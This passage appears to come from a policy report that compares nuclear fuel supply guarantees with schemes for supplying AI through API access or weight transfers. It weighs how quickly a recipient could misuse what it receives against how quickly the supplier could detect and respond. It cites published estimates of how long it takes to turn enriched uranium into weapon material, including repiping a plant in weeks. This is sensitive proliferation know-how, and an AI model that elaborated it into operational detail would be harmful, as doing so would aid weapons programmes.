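The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal bomb parts. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as the oxide, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the bomb.

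Under the agency's guidance, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes it, detection time should roughly match conversion time. This standard is too weak for a supplier because it leaves no time to respond. If conversion takes three months and inspectors come every three months, they could discover the loss on the day the state finishes the last part.

The IAEA's estimate that it takes three to twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon components assumes that the state already has an enrichment plant. A state without one would need years to build it, and inspectors would normally notice within a year that fuel was missing. That gives the supplier ample warning if the state really has no plant. But *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management* notes that Libya and Iran each worked on centrifuges for some twenty years before the IAEA found out,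 so the supplier also needs the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol.

A state with low-enriched uranium fuel and even a small enrichment plant could produce a bomb's worth of material in two to three months, and a commercial plant could be much faster. According to an expert whom Habib and colleagues consulted, a well-prepared state could repipe a sealed plant in as little as two weeks, or in the worst case reach weapon-usable enrichment in hours by recycling the uranium. Other governments would notice immediately if the state seized the plant, but stopping fuel deliveries would not hurt it until its reactor next needed refuelling, perhaps a year later. The scheme therefore holds only if the supplier or its allies can do something that works within weeks.

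Whether a scheme based on API access will hold depends on what the recipient is trying to make. Copying a broad set of skills takes millions of answers and then a training run, so a provider can stop it before it is finished. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. The provider can't recall the answers it has already sent, though, and it has much less time to catch someone copying a narrow skill, which may take only a few thousand answers. The recipient can use working attack code immediately, so the provider has to block it before sending it.

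A supplier that transfers a copy of a model's weights can't keep control of them, because the recipient can copy them in hours and the supplier may never notice. Unless locks built into the chips that run the model prove reliable, the supplier should transfer only a model it would accept the recipient keeping for good and running without its safeguards.

A stock of reactor fuel and a copy of a model's weights both protect the recipient from a cutoff, but the weights give away far more of the supplier's advantage. A state without an enrichment plant can do little with five years of fuel except run its reactor, whereas an irrevocable copy of a leading model passes on nearly all of the model's power.

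The fuel stock is harmless only while the state has no enrichment plant. Five years of fuel for one large reactor is about 93 tonnes, and a state with enough centrifuges could turn it into material for about 140 bombs. A supplier that agrees to a large stock should therefore include a term that, if the recipient starts to enrich, ends the agreement and requires the return of the unused fuel. The supplier might not get the fuel back, so it should also deliver the stock in stages.

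AI has a partial equivalent of the safe fuel stock. If a supplier helps a recipient install a model no stronger than those already available for download, the model itself gives the recipient nothing new. In the illustrative case, a substitute of this kind cuts the loss from 22 to 8. The chips are more sensitive because a cluster large enough to serve a country can also train models, so a supplier could limit the cluster to the size that essential services need.

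### What each remedy does to both tests

| Remedy | Recipient's test | Supplier's test |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Shortens the gap, and lowers the risk if they answer to different governments | Weakens the threat of a cutoff unless all of them would stop for conversion |
| Release by an outside body | Makes it harder for the supplier to block a reserve during a quarrel | Little change if release depends on a clean inspection record |
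| Stated grounds and notice | Lowers the risk and gives time to switch | Adds the notice period to the response time, unless conversion is an exception |
| Reserves | Cover the gap until another seller delivers | Safe for fuel where there is no enrichment plant, unsafe for the weights of a leading model |
| Joint ownership | Helps little if the plant is abroad, a great deal if it is at home | Foreign staff notice misuse quickly, but a host government can still seize the plant |

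Having several suppliers helps the recipient most when their governments are unlikely to fall out with it at the same time. But that independence can make the scheme fail the supplier's test, because a state that one government cuts off for seeking a bomb could turn to another. A scheme can pass both tests if the suppliers compete for ordinary business but have agreed that they will all cut off a recipient that attempts conversion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group comes close to this for reactor fuel. AI has no such group, and a customer whose accounts one company closes for distilling its models can open accounts with another.

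An outside body protects the recipient only if the supplier can't stop it from acting. Habib and colleagues rejected "virtual" reserves, in which enrichment companies promise to set aside some of their capacity, because recipients would still depend on the suppliers to keep that promise. They proposed a physical stock of 480 tonnes, owned by the IAEA and stored at commercial enrichment plants. Their proposal is weaker for storing the stock there, since the host governments could refuse to let it leave.

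Their detailed rules would have protected recipients better than the IAEA's present bank does in several ways. A state would register its supply contract in advance, so that the agency could certify it before any dispute. During a cutoff, the state would pay the original contract price for the rest of the contract's term, which would protect it from a price rise as well as a shortage. It would also have twelve months to clear up questions about its nuclear programme, whereas an open question before the IAEA's Board disqualifies an applicant to the present bank. This grace period creates a risk for the supplier, because a state with a secret plant could use the twelve months to finish converting its fuel.

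For AI, the most developed proposal for stated grounds for intervention comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an agency that matches the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in misuse would bring narrower access and more logging, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The agency would review an urgent claim within 72 hours and publish a written finding within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed the deadline.

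In the AI example without a substitute, a cutoff that lapsed after a month would mean a loss of about 0.8, so relying on the service would still be the better choice even if a cutoff came every year. But a finding that confirmed the danger could keep the service off for much longer. Rasser's main concern is also American competitiveness, and his plan gives foreign customers no right to be heard. He would build the agency on CAISI, which by his account has about 30 staff and spends roughly a tenth as much as its British counterpart, so the agency would need far more money before anyone could rely on its deadlines.

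Woodward and Rogoyski ask for similar terms from the recipient's side, including published criteria, consultation before a restriction, exemptions for allies and some remedy afterwards. They admit to generalising from the single case of June 2026. They are not suspicious enough of exemptions for allies, because a list of favoured countries lowers the risk for those on it but makes the threat of removal another form of leverage.

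Requiring notice before a cutoff poses the least risk to the supplier where conversion is slowest. A year's notice on fuel deliveries delays the supplier's response by a year, which is tolerable if the recipient would need five years to build a plant. A year's notice to an API customer who is writing attack code would be absurd. A sensible contract therefore lets the supplier suspend service immediately on evidence of conversion, with a quick outside review, and requires long notice before suspension for any other reason. The notice should last at least as long as the recipient would need to switch, so that it stays supplied in the meantime without keeping a stockpile.

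How well joint ownership works depends mostly on where the plant is. Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it a financial claim on a French plant but no uranium. A shared plant on the recipient's soil protects the recipient far better. Foreign partners would notice a seizure at once, but the supplier would then have only weeks to respond. Habib and colleagues suggested that a group of countries could qualify for a plant together once their combined reactor capacity matched that of ten large reactors. If the plant were in the member country least likely to want a bomb, the other members would have to trust only that government.

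### Signs that a scheme is failing

Rasser reads allies' efforts to route around American AI as evidence that they no longer trust American decisions. But some hedging is healthy, because a careful recipient would sign up a second supplier and keep a stock even if it trusted the first supplier completely. Hedging becomes a warning sign when a recipient spends more on it than the risk justifies.

By the break-even rule, a country in the example that pays for its own AI capacity when a good open-weight substitute exists is acting as if it expected a cutoff in three years out of four. Hardly any government expects that, so either the country has another motive, such as prestige or military use, or the supplier has overestimated the substitute. The same reasoning applies to a state with one reactor that turns down a cheap domestic fuel stockpile and insists on an enrichment plant.

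Conversion usually requires steps that peaceful use doesn't, such as making uranium metal or enriching uranium to 60 percent, neither of which an ordinary power reactor needs. The supplier also has less time to respond when inspectors wait longer for access or spent fuel stays in the pond past its return date. None of these signs proves bad intent, but each is a reason to repeat the timing test with the new figures.

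Recipients should watch for conditions from the supplier that are unrelated to conversion. During a trade dispute, an official may mention the power to stop supply, or a renewed contract may add grounds for a cutoff that the first one lacked. A supplier may also keep providing the old model or fuel type while quietly excluding some customers from the next one, which increases L without any formal breach.

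A scheme can also decay if the two sides never test it. For example, the recipient can switch to its backup for a day each year, and the supplier can run a mock breach to see how long its staff take to notice.
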